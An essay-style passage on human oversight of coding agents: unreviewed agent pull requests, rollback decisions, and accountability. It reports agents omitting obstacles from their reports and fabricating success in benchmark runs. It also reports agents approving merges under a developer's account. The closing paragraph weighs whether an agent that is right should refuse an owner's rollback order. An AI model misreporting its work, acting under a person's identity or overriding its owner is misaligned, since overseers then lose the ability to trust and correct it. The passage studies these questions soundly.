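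Authorising a destructive command requires both recognising the danger and getting consent from whoever would lose work. A model can warn that `git reset --hard` will destroy two hours of a colleague's uncommitted work, but it can't consent on the colleague's behalf. A fixed rule can make the agent wait for that consent. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

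### Reviews that leave no trace

Pull requests by coding agents often have no recorded human review, which limits people's chances to catch bad changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4% and reviews only by other agents for 22.7%. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

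In repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, so the missing reviews aren't particular to agents' code. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with almost none on human pull requests.

The record may miss people who read a change and approved it without commenting. It can also make review look more thorough than it was, because Duma and colleagues counted comments such as "thanks" as human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

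A careful reviewer also depends on what the agent reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two of its tests these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests, and extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Such omissions are less blatant than the fabricated success in some of the Terminal-Bench runs, but they can also lead someone to keep a change they should roll back.

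People also notice problems late. Each prompt in Anthropic's 400,000 sessions led to about ten actions on average, while failed runs on Terminal-Bench typically had one step between the decisive error and lock-in. The tasks differ, but a user who reads the result only at the end of a turn will often be too late to prevent the error. They can still undo it, but the longer they wait, the more good work they are likely to lose.

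No one knows how often people roll back work that was fine, because private rollbacks leave no public record. People surely do it sometimes. A user who sees payroll fail may restore yesterday's version of the whole project when only one line is wrong. Another may blame the agent for a test that was already broken.

### Answering for the result

A person who approves a change formally takes responsibility for it, but a recorded approval may not reflect a person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where agents opened nearly all of one lead developer's pull requests from that developer's account. Agents also issued commands to approve and merge changes. The record can show that an agent issued a command, but not whether a person had decided on it.

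A project that requires a second person's approval could therefore get one in that person's name even though they never considered the change. No test or second model can fix this, because a person's decision is missing. Separate accounts for agents would at least show when an approval hadn't come from a person.

Many open-source projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. Of the 44 documents it surveyed that took a position on pull requests, 12 would restrict who may submit them, and only one would drop pull requests and human review altogether.

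### A temporary gap or a lasting authority

One view is that people order rollbacks only because agents aren't yet good enough at deciding when to revert. Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than their users allow. Its own staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The share of all Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code also fell, from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026.

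These trends fit that view but don't establish it. People step in less when an agent improves, but also when they trust it more or give it different work. The gains from letting agents rewind themselves are more direct evidence, although the best results relied on a checker that reported when the work was wrong.

In a fairer test, researchers would give an agent and an experienced developer the same record of an unfinished run, with no hint about whether it was failing. Each would decide whether to go back and to which state. The researchers could then continue the run from both choices and compare the results on hidden tests. If agents matched developers even in projects with poor tests, there would be little need for human skill. If developers' choices kept improving the results of each new generation of models, the gap between agents and developers would seem much less likely to be temporary.

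The other view is that the decision belongs to people however good agents become, because a rollback can cancel a colleague's work or discard a customer's data, and someone has to be accountable for that. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that much of the company's recent progress came from AI helping to build its successors, but that people will keep oversight of the process.

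Supporters of this view usually also expect human authority to make a practical difference. Researchers can test that, though benchmark scores can't settle who has the right to decide. The supporters' case would be stronger if teams with a named person in charge of irreversible steps had fewer serious accidents, or repaired them faster, than similar teams that relied on automatic checks. It would be weaker if the named people approved dangerous steps as readily as the testers did.

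A company could also remain responsible for agents' rollbacks without having anyone approve each one. Businesses are already responsible for automatic payments that no employee has looked at. If the same arrangement worked for rollbacks without causing more accidents, and customers could still get mistakes corrected, people would need authority over the rules but not over each rollback.

The two views conflict most sharply when the agent is right and the person is wrong. For example, an agent correctly warns that restoring yesterday's billing program will break a tax report due tonight, and the owner tells it to go ahead anyway. If people should decide only because they are better at it, the agent should refuse once its record is better than theirs, but if the owner has the right to decide, it should restore the program after giving the warning.
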